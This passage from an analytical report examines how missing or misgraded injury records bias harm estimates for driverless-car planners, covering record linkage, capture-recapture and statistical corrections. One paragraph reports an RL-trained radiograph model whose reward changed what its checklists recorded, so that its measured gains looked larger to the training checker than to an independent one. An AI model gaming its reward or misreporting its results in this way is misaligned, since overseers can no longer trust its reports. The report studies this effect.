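So far, the recording rates have been fixed, but the problem is harder when an optimiser, or the people responsible for it, can change them. Suppose a manager must cut the recorded injuries on route A from 7 to 5.6. Preventing two of the ten injuries would meet this target, and so would recording 56 per cent of them instead of 70. If filling in fewer forms is cheaper than making the road safer, the target gives the manager a reason to record fewer injuries instead of preventing them.

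Public services have responded to targets in this way. In 2014 a British parliamentary committee concluded that numerical targets had given police in England and Wales an incentive to misrecord crime. The police inspectorate estimated the same year that forces failed to record about 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, though some of those omissions came from heavy workloads and poor training rather than targets. English ambulance services had a target of reaching most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that recorded times bunched just below eight minutes and that an inspection found altered times in about a third of services.

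Bonus hunger among insured drivers is a milder example because nobody falsifies anything. A driverless-car company has similar room for judgement when it estimates whether the damage from a scrape exceeds NHTSA's reporting threshold. Patrol feedback differs because the software changes the record even though nobody has a reason to distort it.

An AI system can also learn to write its records differently. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A separate model read the checklist and judged whether a sentence about the patient was true. The first model earned a reward when that judgement was correct. During training, any finding missing from the checklist counted as absent.

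Before training, the model listed 10.4 of the 12 findings on average. After three separate training runs, it listed 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. The reward therefore did not consistently make the model omit findings, but it did change what the checklists contained. Putting the checklists into the training format, mainly by entering missing findings as absent, raised the measured gain from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points according to the checker used in training, but lowered it from 7.0 to 3.1 points according to an independent checker. The same problem arises with harm records whenever a developer treats an unrecorded injury as no injury.

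### What experiments on flawed rewards show

No published experiment appears to have compared the same planner trained on corrected and on uncorrected harm records. The Bogotá comparison of forecasts from complete and incomplete crime records came close, but its models ranked places and did not learn how to act.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared agents trained on flawed and repaired rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a simple grid world. In the pandemic simulation, the flawed reward left out the political downside of lockdowns, so the agent kept strict rules even when infections were low. Their method repeatedly collects judgements of whether the agent or a reference policy behaved better, and uses them to learn a correction to add to the reward. Agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four simulations, though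 in the insulin simulation performance eventually declined with further training.

They also found that correcting the reward in only a few situations may be enough, so a developer might not have to correct the whole file of harm records. But the simulator had access to the true reward and generated the answers to the comparisons. To correct harm records, somebody would have to find out about injuries that nobody reported.

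Gao, Ding and colleagues' (2025) *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* is closer to EthicAR. When an agent exceeds its cost limit, training moves it towards actions with low estimated costs, some of which are too low because of random error. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates with average costs over 1,000 simulated episodes and found them consistently too low. Their remedy stores past unsafe situations and adds a cost to similar ones, which substantially reduced violations of the limit. The simulator reported every unsafe event, so the underestimates came from estimation error rather than missing records. Underestimated costs should also lead to broken limits when the costs are learned from harm records, but the remedy cannot store unsafe events that never entered the data.

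Some reward errors do little damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified version of the reinforcement learning used for language models. They found that an error usually has little effect if it makes an option look worse than the agent's average, because the agent avoids that option anyway. Some errors even help by steering the agent away from a mediocre option it would otherwise settle on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues identify overoptimistic rewards as the harmful kind of error, and harm missing from the records makes rewards overoptimistic.

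Shang and colleagues also prove that an error matters little if the agent was very unlikely to choose the affected option at the start of training. This protection is limited, because the initial probability must be smaller the longer training lasts. It doesn't apply to a planner like the Munich one, which calculates a cost for every trajectory it generates and picks the one with the lowest cost.

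### When the choice stays the same

A biased cost changes the decision only if the bias is large compared with the true difference between options. If route B caused 20 harms instead of 14, the record would contain 8 for B and 7 for A, and the optimiser would correctly choose A. It would also choose A if B caused 14 harms but the record contained 60 per cent of them, or 8.4.

Random errors matter less for the same reason. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options with equally spaced true values. When the values are identical, an optimiser picks any particular option a third of the time. It picks the best one 73 per cent of the time when the spacing is one standard deviation of the estimates, and 98 per cent when it is three. The error in the chosen option's estimate shrinks more slowly. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the estimate is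 too favourable by 0.54 standard deviations, where the original paper gave 0.22.

For serious road injuries, the bias from missing records may be small, since NHTSA estimates that 6 per cent or less are missing. If that held for every kind of road user, missing records could make the worse of two options look better only when their numbers of serious injuries differed by about 6 per cent or less. But this is one of NHTSA's weakest estimates, and wrong severity grades could still reverse the order.

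Hard safety limits can also make the bias irrelevant. If a car must always leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, the planner cannot choose a closer pass, however harmless the records make it look. This works because a limit in metres does not depend on the harm function. The Munich planner's risk limit and EthicAR's budget do not give this protection, because an error in the harm function affects them too.

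## What linked records show about missing harm

NHTSA's estimate that police files contain almost every serious injury relies partly on weak evidence from its telephone survey. Record linkage provides a more direct check. Researchers search the police file for each person whom hospitals treated after a crash, and the share they find estimates the reporting probability r(x) for injuries that needed a hospital. However, linkage errors can look very much like reporting errors.

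### How linkage works

The simplest way to link records is exact matching, which pairs two records if they contain the same unique identifier, such as a national identity number. Most police forces and hospitals don't share one. Often the only details in both files are sex, age and date, which may not be enough to identify a person. IRTAD's *Reporting on Serious Road Traffic Casualties*, from the road safety data group of the International Transport Forum, gives the example of two files with 195,000 records between them. Two sexes, 100 ages and 365 days make only 73,000 combinations, which means many people must have the same combination as someone else. Exact matching also misses a true pair when a detail used for matching is mistyped in either file.

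Probabilistic matching instead adds up the evidence for and against a match between each pair of records. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out the standard version. For each field, m is the probability that two records agree if they describe the same person, and u is the probability that they agree if they describe different people. Agreement adds log(m/u) to the pair's score, and disagreement adds log((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The table gives some plausible values, with logarithms to base 2.

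| Field | m | u | Score if it agrees | Score if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Age in years | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
| Date | 0.95 | 0.003 | +8.3 | −4.3 |
| Surname shared by 1 person in 100 | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Surname shared by 1 person in 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.2 | −4.3 |

A pair of records needs a high score to be a likely match, because almost all possible pairs are false. Two files of 1,000 records with 500 people in common make a million pairs, so the odds that any one pair is a match are about 1 to 2,000, or −11 on the same scale. Suppose that two records agree on everything except age. With the common surname they score 12.6. Subtracting 11 leaves 1.6, which means the odds are about 3 to 1 that they describe the same person. With the rare surname the odds are about 300 to 1. Adding the scores for different fields assumes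 that errors in those fields are independent.

Somebody then has to choose the thresholds for linking two records. Fellegi and Sunter use two. The computer links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to review. They proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review. Many researchers cannot do this review, so they use a single cut-off. Setting it higher misses more true matches but links fewer records that belong to different people.

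### How linkage errors imitate reporting errors

Suppose that police recorded a share r of a hospital's patients. The linkage finds a share s of the true matches, and wrongly links a share f of the patients who are not in the police file. The researcher then measures

measured share = s × r + f × (1 − r)

This has the same form as the earlier equation for wrong severity grades. If r is 0.6, s is 0.9 and f is 0.05, the researcher finds 56 per cent of patients in the police file instead of 60. The researcher can't tell a missed match from an injury that police failed to record, and a false match makes an unrecorded injury appear recorded. False matches matter most when police record few of the injuries. If police recorded only 10 per cent of patients, the researcher would find 13.5 per cent, and a third of those links would be wrong.

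Linkage errors distort comparisons between groups more than totals. If the linkage finds 90 per cent of true matches for one group and 70 per cent for another, the measured shares are 56 and 44 per cent even though police recorded both groups equally well. This might happen because the second group's addresses are often out of date. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* cites systematic reviews which found that linkage often misses vulnerable people, whom administrative records are also suspected of missing. In a simulation of two intensive care units, *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* found that errors concentrated in one unit's data distorted the difference in infection rates by up to 38 per cent, even when 70 per cent of records matched.

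Researchers can estimate how many links are false by adding records that cannot have a true match. *Linking Police and Hospital data on Road Accidents in England* (2012) did this by adding police records from 2003 and 2005 to the 2004 file and changing their dates to 2004. Any hospital record that linked to one of these had to be a false match, and the test suggested that about 3 per cent of all links were false. Missed matches were a much bigger problem. The paper estimates that the linkage missed about 5 per cent of matches when the police had recorded the injured person's postcode, and nearly 50 per cent when they had not. Police recorded a postcode in about 40 per cent of cases in 1999 and 85 per cent in 2009, so the number of links would have risen over the decade even if police reporting had not changed.

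### British Columbia: three sources and three meanings of "serious"

In British Columbia, Canada, every vehicle owner must buy basic insurance from the same company, so its claims describe crashes across the whole province. Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues (2025), in *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries*, combined these claims with police reports and hospital admissions from 2015 to 2019. A data centre had matched the records to a directory of residents and given each person an anonymous number. The researchers treated two records as the same injury if the numbers matched and the dates were within three days of each other. They left out passengers, whom police reports often didn't identify, and crashes without a motor vehicle.

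This produced 57,097 distinct serious injuries. The ascertainment rate is the share of these that one source captured.

| | Drivers | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries in any source | 48,198 | 2,641 | 6,258 |
| Captured by insurance claims | 95.7% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Captured by police reports | 12.4% | 25.2% | 36.5% |
| Captured by hospital admissions | 10.1% | 28.4% | 36.8% |
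| People admitted to hospital | 4,850 | 751 | 2,305 |
| Of these, found in insurance claims | 72.0% | 68.6% | 71.8% |
| Of these, found in police reports | 61.4% | 45.8% | 48.1% |

One sentence in the paper's results swaps the insurance rates for cyclists and pedestrians, but the underlying counts (2,201 of 2,641 cyclists and 4,787 of 6,258 pedestrians) confirm the order shown here.

The police, the hospital data and the insurer each use a different definition of "serious", so the 12.4 per cent for drivers does not mean that police miss seven in eight serious injuries. For the police, a serious injury is one that requires an overnight stay in hospital, while in the hospital data every admission counts as serious. The insurer relies on a claims adjuster's first assessment or a list of injury types, and it reclassifies a minor injury as serious if it involves the spine. Only 7.6 per cent of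 the drivers with a serious injury in the claims data had a matching hospital admission. Most of the drivers in the total were therefore never admitted, and the police would not have called them seriously injured.

Hospital admission is a fairer common standard. When the total includes every serious claim, police appear to record three times as large a share of injured pedestrians as of injured drivers, but among people admitted to hospital, they recorded a larger share of the drivers. Insurance claims also look less complete by this standard, since they omit more than a quarter of the people admitted in each group.

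Branion-Calles and colleagues then asked which hospital patients were missing from both other sources. Among patients they could identify, 24.0 per cent of drivers, 22.1 per cent of cyclists and 16.7 per cent of pedestrians were missing from both. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for the other characteristics in the study. A ratio above 1 means that a group's injuries were more likely to be missing.

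| Group and comparison | Drivers | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received income assistance, against those who did not | 2.48 | 2.18 | 3.12 |
| Northern region, against the densely populated Fraser region | 4.69 | 2.97 | 1.89 |
| Aged 65 or over, against 45 to 54 | 12.59 | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| Rural, against urban | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.49 |

If 12 per cent of other pedestrians' injuries were missing, an odds ratio of 3.12 would imply that about 30 per cent were missing for pedestrians on income assistance, which is 2.5 times the share rather than 3.12 times. Chance could explain the rural results for cyclists and pedestrians, and the result for older cyclists. The pattern for income assistance is more convincing because it appears for all three kinds of road user. The very high figure for older drivers is harder to interpret because some of it could come from the linkage, which would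 not match an older person who went into hospital more than three days after a crash.

Among hospital patients, police were less likely to capture injuries to drivers on income assistance than injuries to other drivers. The pattern reverses across all serious injuries, where police captured 21.5 per cent of those to drivers on income assistance and 11.8 per cent of those to other drivers. But drivers on income assistance were also twice as likely to have needed hospital admission, and police record injuries that need admission far more often.

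Linkage problems probably exaggerate the gap between drivers and pedestrians or cyclists. The data centre could identify every driver, but it could not identify the person in 1,403 pedestrian records and 392 cyclist records, so Branion-Calles and colleagues had to count each of these records as a separate injury that only one source had captured. Leaving them out raises the insurer's ascertainment rate from 76.5 to 84.8 per cent for pedestrians and from 83.3 to 88.9 per cent for cyclists.

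The effect on police reporting could be larger. Police had recorded 625 seriously injured pedestrians whom nobody could identify. If half of them were admitted to hospital, police reports would have captured about 62 per cent of admitted pedestrians, the same share as for drivers, instead of 48 per cent. Branion-Calles and colleagues acknowledge that unidentified people make their ascertainment rates too low, and they recommend that police and insurers record better identifying details.

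### Why linkage rates range from 4 to 64 per cent

Other places have produced very different results.

| Place | Patients in the hospital data | Share found in police records |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | Admitted to hospital | 64% |
| San Francisco | Emergency and trauma patients at one hospital | 43% |
| England | Admitted after a transport accident | 32% |
| Melaka Tengah, Malaysia | All recorded crash patients | 4% |

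Much of this variation comes from what each hospital file includes. Many of the English patients had accidents that police are not supposed to record, such as those on private land. Excluding these patients raises the linked share from 32 to 41 per cent, and also excluding cyclists who fell without hitting anything raises it to 48. Police recorded only 3 per cent of those falls, but 59 per cent of the cyclists hit by a car or van, about the same as for pedestrians in such collisions. Studies that pool falls and collisions can therefore greatly understate how often police record the kind of cyclist collisions a driverless car might cause.

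Western Australia's overall rate also averages groups with very different rates. Linkage using names found police reports for 79 per cent of drivers but only 29 per cent of motorcyclists in single-vehicle crashes.

*What is counted counts* (Soltani, Schwarcz and colleagues, 2022) found police reports for 61 per cent of injured pedestrians and 34 per cent of injured cyclists in San Francisco. The researchers matched names by sound, allowed one typing error in a date of birth, and compared the streets in police and ambulance records. The overall rate of 43 per cent includes emergency patients with minor injuries, whom police are less likely to meet. The city's police file also omits freeway crashes, and the researchers excluded reports made later at a police station. Patients without a police report were more often Hispanic or Black than people who appeared only in police reports. The researchers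 suggest that distrust of the police may be one reason.

Missed matches probably don't explain the Malaysian result. *Matching of police and hospital road crash casualty records* (2018) used personal identity numbers as well as names, and found 86 per cent of the police records in the hospital file. But the police recorded only 362 people in a year when the hospital recorded 7,625. About 90 per cent of deaths appeared in both files, compared with 10 per cent of men's severe injuries and about 1 per cent of slight ones. Malaysian law requires drivers to report a crash only if more than one motor vehicle was involved, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

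The San Francisco data also cast doubt on NHTSA's figures for serious injuries. Of 367 patients with an Injury Severity Score above 15, which requires at least one serious injury, 90 (25 per cent) had no police report. NHTSA assumes 6 per cent or less. Freeway crashes could account for part of the difference. If police did miss a quarter of serious injuries nationally, and NHTSA's estimates for everybody else were right, the ratio r₁/r₀ would be between 1.3 and 1.6 instead of between 1.6 and 2.1. A harm function fitted to the file would then overstate severity by less, but the file would be missing many more serious injuries than NHTSA assumes.

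### Estimating what both sources missed

Linking records reveals injuries that one source recorded and another missed. To estimate how many injuries both sources missed, researchers use capture-recapture, a method from ecology in which biologists mark and release the fish they catch, then count how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

Let N be the true number of injuries, n₁ and n₂ the numbers in each source, and m the number in both (a different m from the one in linkage scores). If the sources are independent, the first source captures the same share of the second source's injuries as it does of all injuries:

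m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If police record 300 injuries, hospitals record 200, and 100 appear in both files, the estimated total is 600. The two files contain 400 different injuries, so an estimated 200 are in neither.

The formula fails if some injuries are easier to capture than others in both sources. Suppose there are 200 severe injuries, each with a 0.9 chance of appearing in the police file and the same chance of appearing in the hospital file, and 800 minor ones, with chances of 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The table gives the expected counts.

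| | True number | Police | Hospital | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 | 200 |
| Minor | 800 | 160 | 80 | 16 | 800 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 340 | 260 | 178 | 497 |

Pooling the rows gives an estimate of less than half the true number of injuries. Severe injuries make up most of the overlap between sources, so each source seems to capture a larger share of all injuries than it does. Estimating each row separately recovers both numbers exactly, because within each row every injury has the same chance of capture and the sources are independent.

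Real sources are rarely independent, even within a row. IRTAD notes that police who reach a crash first usually alert the ambulance service, so an injury in one file is more likely to be in the other. If this raised the overlap for minor injuries from 16 to 40, the estimate for those injuries would fall from 800 to 320. IRTAD therefore treats such estimates for road injuries as a likely lower bound.

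Missed links instead make the estimate too high, because they make the overlap too small. If the linkage finds only 80 per cent of true matches and makes no false ones, the estimate is 25 per cent too high. In a French study of the Rhône area in 2001, which IRTAD describes, the estimate of non-fatal injuries fell from 16,130 to 14,471 as the researchers improved the linkage and found more matches. Separating the data by severity, type of road user and whether another party was involved made less difference, raising the estimate from about 15,630 to 16,130 with the same formula.

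Statisticians have developed corrections for linkage errors. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, offers one that also makes it easier to calculate the uncertainty, and so to decide how many records to recheck by hand. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) estimates linkage accuracy from the number of links each record receives, without a manual check.

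The French figures also show that reporting varies with injury severity and type of road user. The rates in the table are the police counts divided by the capture-recapture estimates from the study's strictest linkage. Severe injuries are those scoring 9 or more on a scale closely related to the Injury Severity Score.

| Road user | Severe injuries in police file | Other injuries in police file | Ratio |
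|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 72% | 37% | 2.0 |
| Car occupants, other party involved | 64% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Cyclists | 19% | 5% | 3.5 |

The ratio estimates r₁/r₀, the factor by which the police file inflates the odds that an injury is severe. The ratio for cyclists is well above the others, so a harm function fitted to this file would exaggerate their fragility relative to car occupants, even though the file contains fewer than one in five of their severe injuries. Only 18 severely injured cyclists appeared in the police file, and the cyclist figures include people who fell without hitting anybody, because there were too few records to separate them. The ratio for collisions with cars could be much lower.

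Capture-recapture has also produced estimates that are clearly too high. In Barcelona, researchers used police and hospital records to estimate how many people died within 30 days of a crash in 2004, and compared the result with the forensic institute's register. The register contained between 47 and 71 deaths, depending on whether some crashes had happened inside the city. The estimate was 89 with two sources and 103 with three. The researchers concluded that their data violated all the method's assumptions. Simply combining police and emergency records and removing duplicates gave 67.

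A Dutch estimate of road casualties is less precise than it looks. In *Correction for underreporting of road traffic casualties in the Netherlands*, Bos, Reurings and Derriks estimated that 129,617 people were admitted to hospital after road crashes between 1997 and 2003. They estimated that the hospital file contained 94 per cent of these people, the police file contained 49 per cent, and only 2,826 people were in neither. But 27,069 people whom police had recorded as hospitalised had no match in the hospital file, and the researchers could not tell which of them had never been admitted and which had a hospital record that the linkage missed. They assumed that 4 per cent of everybody police had recorded as hospitalised were truly missing from the hospital file. Assuming 8 per cent would have roughly doubled the estimated number missing from both files.

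### What linkage cannot find

Capture-recapture can estimate how many injuries both sources missed by chance, but not how many had no chance of entering either. Suppose the worked example had another 300 injured people who avoided both police and hospitals, perhaps because they feared deportation or a large bill. The counts in the formula would stay the same, and so would the estimate. Adding records from a third institution would help only if some of these people used it.

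Hospital data also miss some road injuries, because researchers identify them by a code for the cause of injury, and staff sometimes enter the wrong code or none. IRTAD reports that about 15 per cent of serious road injuries in Dutch hospital data had an incorrect code. In England, up to 10 per cent of all hospital injury records had no cause code, about as many as were coded as transport accidents. If even a small share of those uncoded records were road injuries, the hospital count would be noticeably too low.

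Admission also depends on factors other than the injury. Hospitals may admit children and older people as a precaution, and some hospitals admit patients with the same injury more often than others do. In the Netherlands, the number of admitted crash patients with minor injuries or none rose over the years, while the number with moderate injuries from motor vehicle crashes fell. A harm measure that counted admissions would have mixed changes in hospital practice with changes in road injuries.

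Linking records also adds little about the circumstances of the injuries that police missed. In San Francisco, researchers knew the location of 98 per cent of injuries that appeared in both police and hospital records, but only 18 per cent of those that appeared only in hospital and ambulance data. A hospital record can show that a cyclist broke a hip, but it does not contain the change in velocity during the collision (Δv), which a harm function needs.

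## Correcting harm estimates and testing the corrections

Linked records give a developer some idea of how many injuries are missing from a police file and who suffered them. Several methods can use this to correct a harm estimate, but all of them need information that the harm records do not contain. If that information is wrong, the corrected estimate can be worse than the original.

### Why records alone cannot separate low harm from low reporting

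Suppose that a driverless-car company knows from its sensors how many cyclists were in collisions of a certain kind, and that police recorded a serious injury for 4 per cent of them. Perhaps 5 per cent were seriously hurt and police recorded 80 per cent of those injuries. Or perhaps 20 per cent were seriously hurt and police recorded 20 per cent. Both explanations produce the same file, because the file shows only a product:

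recorded share = r(x) × h(x)

*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) analyses this problem for patients who may be diagnosed after a study ends. If a model learns both r and h from the records, doubling one and halving the other leaves the fit unchanged, and so does swapping the two functions. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) makes the general point that opposing causal explanations can fit the same training data equally well, so every method for removing bias must assume something about how the data arose.

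### Weighting by the reporting probability

If a developer knows r(x), the simplest correction is to count each recorded harm 1/r(x) times. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves the underlying relation for data in which some true cases are labeled and no false ones are. A police file breaks that condition when officers grade minor injuries as serious, and the weights then multiply these false cases too. Developers should therefore correct the grades before they correct for missing reports.

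The earlier choice between two routes shows how accurate the weights must be. Route A had 7 recorded harms and a true reporting probability of 0.7, while route B had 5.6 recorded harms and a true reporting probability of 0.4. The correct weights give 10 harms for A and 14 for B, which switches the optimiser's choice from B to A. The table keeps A's weight correct and varies the estimate for B.

| Estimated reporting probability for B | Corrected harms on A | Corrected harms on B | Route chosen |
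|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 18.7 | A |
| 0.40 (true value) | 10 | 14 | A |
| 0.50 | 10 | 11.2 | A |
| 0.56 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 0.60 | 10 | 9.3 | B |

With any estimate above 0.56, the optimiser still chooses the more harmful route. Only the ratio between the two reporting probabilities affects the choice, and the order reverses only if A's probability is more than 1.25 times B's.

Weighting also magnifies random variation in the counts. If 7 and 5.6 are long-run yearly averages and the counts vary randomly around them, a developer who applies the correct weights to a single year's counts will find more harm on B only about 70 per cent of the time. Weighting also cannot recover the harm on a route where none of it is recorded.

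A severity function, like the Munich one, needs separate weights for serious injuries (1/r₁) and other outcomes (1/r₀). If r₁/r₀ is the same in every situation, subtracting ln(r₁/r₀) from the intercept has the same effect as weighting.

### Undoing wrong severity grades

Wrong grades turn the true risk of serious injury into a recorded risk along a straight line, so a developer who knows the sensitivity Se and specificity Sp can reverse the calculation:

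h(x) = [h_rec(x) − (1 − Sp)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It assumes that Se and Sp are the same in every situation. With the earlier values of 0.5 and 0.95, it correctly turns a recorded risk of 23 per cent into 40. But in the earlier example where officers judged violent crashes partly by the wreckage, they recorded a true risk of 40 per cent as 37, which the formula would raise to 71. Dividing by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.45 here, also makes random error 2.2 times as large.

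A KABCO-to-MAIS translator works from a table that gives the probability of a serious injury for each police grade. The developer multiplies each probability by the share of people with that grade and adds up the results:

h(x) = Σ P(serious | grade) × share with that grade in situation x

This assumes that a grade means the same thing in situation x as in the crashes used to build the translator. That is usually false, because a person graded A is more likely to be seriously injured if the crash was violent than if it was gentle. The table below compares the two methods in the worked example. The translator was built from crashes in which the true risk of serious injury is 10 per cent. In those crashes, 53 per cent of the people graded as serious are seriously hurt, as are 5.5 per cent of the others.

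| True risk | Recorded risk | Inverted, correct specificity (0.95) | Inverted, specificity taken as 0.91 | Translator from average crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 2% | −7.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 10% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 40% | 23% | 40% | 34% | 16% |

The translator is exactly right on average, which suits FMCSA's use of such tables, but it makes the harm curve even flatter than the uncorrected grades did. Separate tables for each kind of crash and range of speeds would fix this if there were enough linked hospital records to fill them. Inversion keeps the curve steep, but a small error in the assumed specificity gives gentle collisions a negative risk. Software would normally replace a negative risk with zero, and the planner would then treat those collisions as harmless.

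Developers can also build the correction into training. A training loss is a penalty for predictions that disagree with the data. Let L₁ be the loss if the person was seriously hurt and L₀ the loss if not. The noise-corrected losses are

for a person recorded as serious: [Sp × L₁ − (1 − Se) × L₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)

for anybody else: [Se × L₀ − (1 − Sp) × L₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

On average, the corrected losses equal the losses that the true grades would have produced. With the example values, a person whose injury is recorded as serious contributes 2.1 L₁ − 1.1 L₀ to the total. Because of the subtracted term, a flexible model that can memorise individual records can reduce its total loss without limit under the usual logarithmic loss. It does this by pushing the predicted probability of injury towards 1 for everyone whose injury is recorded as serious.

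The formula also needs separate values for each group if officers grade groups differently. To test what happens without correction, Jones and Glocker relabelled 25 per cent of one group's positive cases as negative in eleven medical imaging comparisons, trained models on the altered labels and tested them on the correct ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the images revealed little about group membership, because the affected group benefited from the other group's correct labels. Where a model could easily tell the groups apart, it learned the wrong labels for the affected group.

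In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on seven datasets and found that wrong labels contributed more to discrimination than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group did. Collecting more police reports about cyclists may therefore help less than grading the existing ones correctly.

### Learning from recorded and unrecorded cases

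Positive-unlabelled learning treats a recorded harm as a definite case and everybody else as unknown. The simplest version assumes that every true case has the same chance c of being recorded, so that

h(x) = P(recorded | x) / c

Elkan and Noto's 2008 method estimates c, the share of true cases that are recorded, by training a model to predict which cases are recorded and averaging its predictions over the recorded cases. This works only if the features make the true cases nearly certain, which they do not in crash data. Suppose that police record 90 per cent of serious injuries, and that the people who suffered them had an average risk of 0.4 based on speed and angle. The method would estimate c at 0.36, and dividing the model's predictions by it would make every estimated risk 2.5 times its true value.

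More general versions let the chance of recording depend on features, which brings back the problem of separating r from h. One solution is to restrict which features can affect recording. Weng and Engelhard tested this on 4,000 simulated patients with four features. Two features determined who had the disease, and the other two determined the time of diagnosis. Half the patients had the disease, and half of those were diagnosed before the study ended. The version that let only the correct two features affect recording ranked patients almost as well as a model trained on true disease status. The version that let all four affect recording failed completely, and methods that assumed a constant chance also did much worse than the restricted version. In a crash file, speed, location and type of road user could all affect both injury and reporting, so a developer would struggle to justify any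 restriction.

Dates can replace that restriction if diagnoses arrive gradually and eventually level off, because the pattern then shows roughly how many are still to come. Insurance claims may behave like this, but a crash that nobody reports within a few days will probably never reach the police. Every version also needs a list of the unrecorded cases and their features, which police files don't contain for unreported crashes.

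### Known totals and other constraints

A developer who cannot measure r(x) may still know something about the answer. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) studied constraints of this kind for patients whom doctors never tested, in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*. A common constraint is a known total H, which the estimates for all situations must match:

Σ share of cases in situation x × h(x) = H

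A total count of harms may not be enough to choose between two routes. Suppose that hospitals count 24 harms on routes A and B together, without recording which route each person used. Reporting probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B fit that total, with 10 harms on A and 14 on B. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.56 also fit, with 14 on A and 10 on B. If the developer also has good evidence that police record between 65 and 75 per cent of harms on A, then A has between 9.3 and 10.8 harms and B has the rest, at least 13.2. This method fails if either the hospital total or the range for police recording is wrong, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the records.

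### A test with remote job postings

The most detailed recent test of these corrections involves pay rather than injury, but the errors have the same structure. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The pay gap was 0.150 in log salary, or about 16 per cent, using the employers' own remote field as the standard, but 0.086, or 9 per cent, using the model's labels.

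Almost every posting that the model labelled remote was remote, so checking those postings would have revealed few errors. But the model missed 55 per cent of remote postings, and among similar jobs, those it missed paid about 8 per cent more than those it caught. It tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work only once, and long postings usually advertised better-paid jobs.

Farahat then kept the number of misses the same but chose the missed postings at random, which raised the estimated gap from 0.086 to 0.128. About two thirds of the bias therefore came from which postings the model missed, and one third from how many it missed.

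The classical correction resembles the Rogan–Gladen formula and assumes that the errors are unrelated to pay. It divides the measured gap by 1 minus the share of wrong cases in each labelled group. Among the jobs most likely to be remote, the true gap was +0.050 and the measured gap was −0.036. Dividing by 0.67 gives −0.054, which is further from the true gap than the uncorrected figure. The same problem could arise with police grades if the serious injuries that officers miss come from different collisions than the ones they catch, as the hidden head and chest injuries in Wisconsin suggest.

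An audit worked better. Farahat had a person and a language model read 650 postings with the pay hidden, drawn from both the labelled and the unlabelled ones. The correction is

corrected average = average of the labels in the whole file + weighted average of (truth − label) in the audit

Each audited posting is weighted by 1 divided by its chance of selection, like the reports in NHTSA's sample. This formula is right on average whatever the pattern of errors, as long as the readers are right. It gave a pay gap of about 0.14, close to the employers' figure, which was not used in the calculation. The 95 per cent interval ran from about 0.08 to 0.19, so the audit alone was barely enough to distinguish the corrected gap from the uncorrected one.

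A larger audit narrows that interval, but a larger file doesn't. Farahat estimates that measuring the effect of remote work on remote jobs with a standard error of 0.05 requires an audit of 750 to 1,100 postings, or 2,100 to 3,000 for an error of 0.03. Hiding the pay from the human reader may matter too. When the reader could see salaries, their judgments of which postings were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply, although this comparison covered only 200 postings. A similar audit of police grades would sample people from every grade, including O, and obtain a medical score from a coder who cannot see what the officer wrote.

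### Delayed diagnoses and hidden wildlife collisions

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the medical records of 186,449 people with their blood tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The tests were an unusually good measure of what records miss, because UK Biobank tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Jeong and colleagues then trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood tests, and used each set to choose the 10% of undiagnosed people most worth testing.

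| Condition suggested by the blood test | People with no record of it | Fewer cases found by models trained on records |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 29% |

The records missed far less diabetes than anaemia, yet training on them caused almost as many cases to be missed, probably because diabetes was recorded very unevenly. Among people with diabetes-range results, the share with a record of diabetes ranged from 20 per cent in the tenth least likely to have one to 98 per cent in the tenth most likely. For anaemia, doctors had recorded the condition in 45 per cent of affected people in the most deprived areas and 34 per cent in the least deprived. A developer who adjusted the estimates on the assumption that anaemia was recorded less often in poorer patients would therefore have made them worse.

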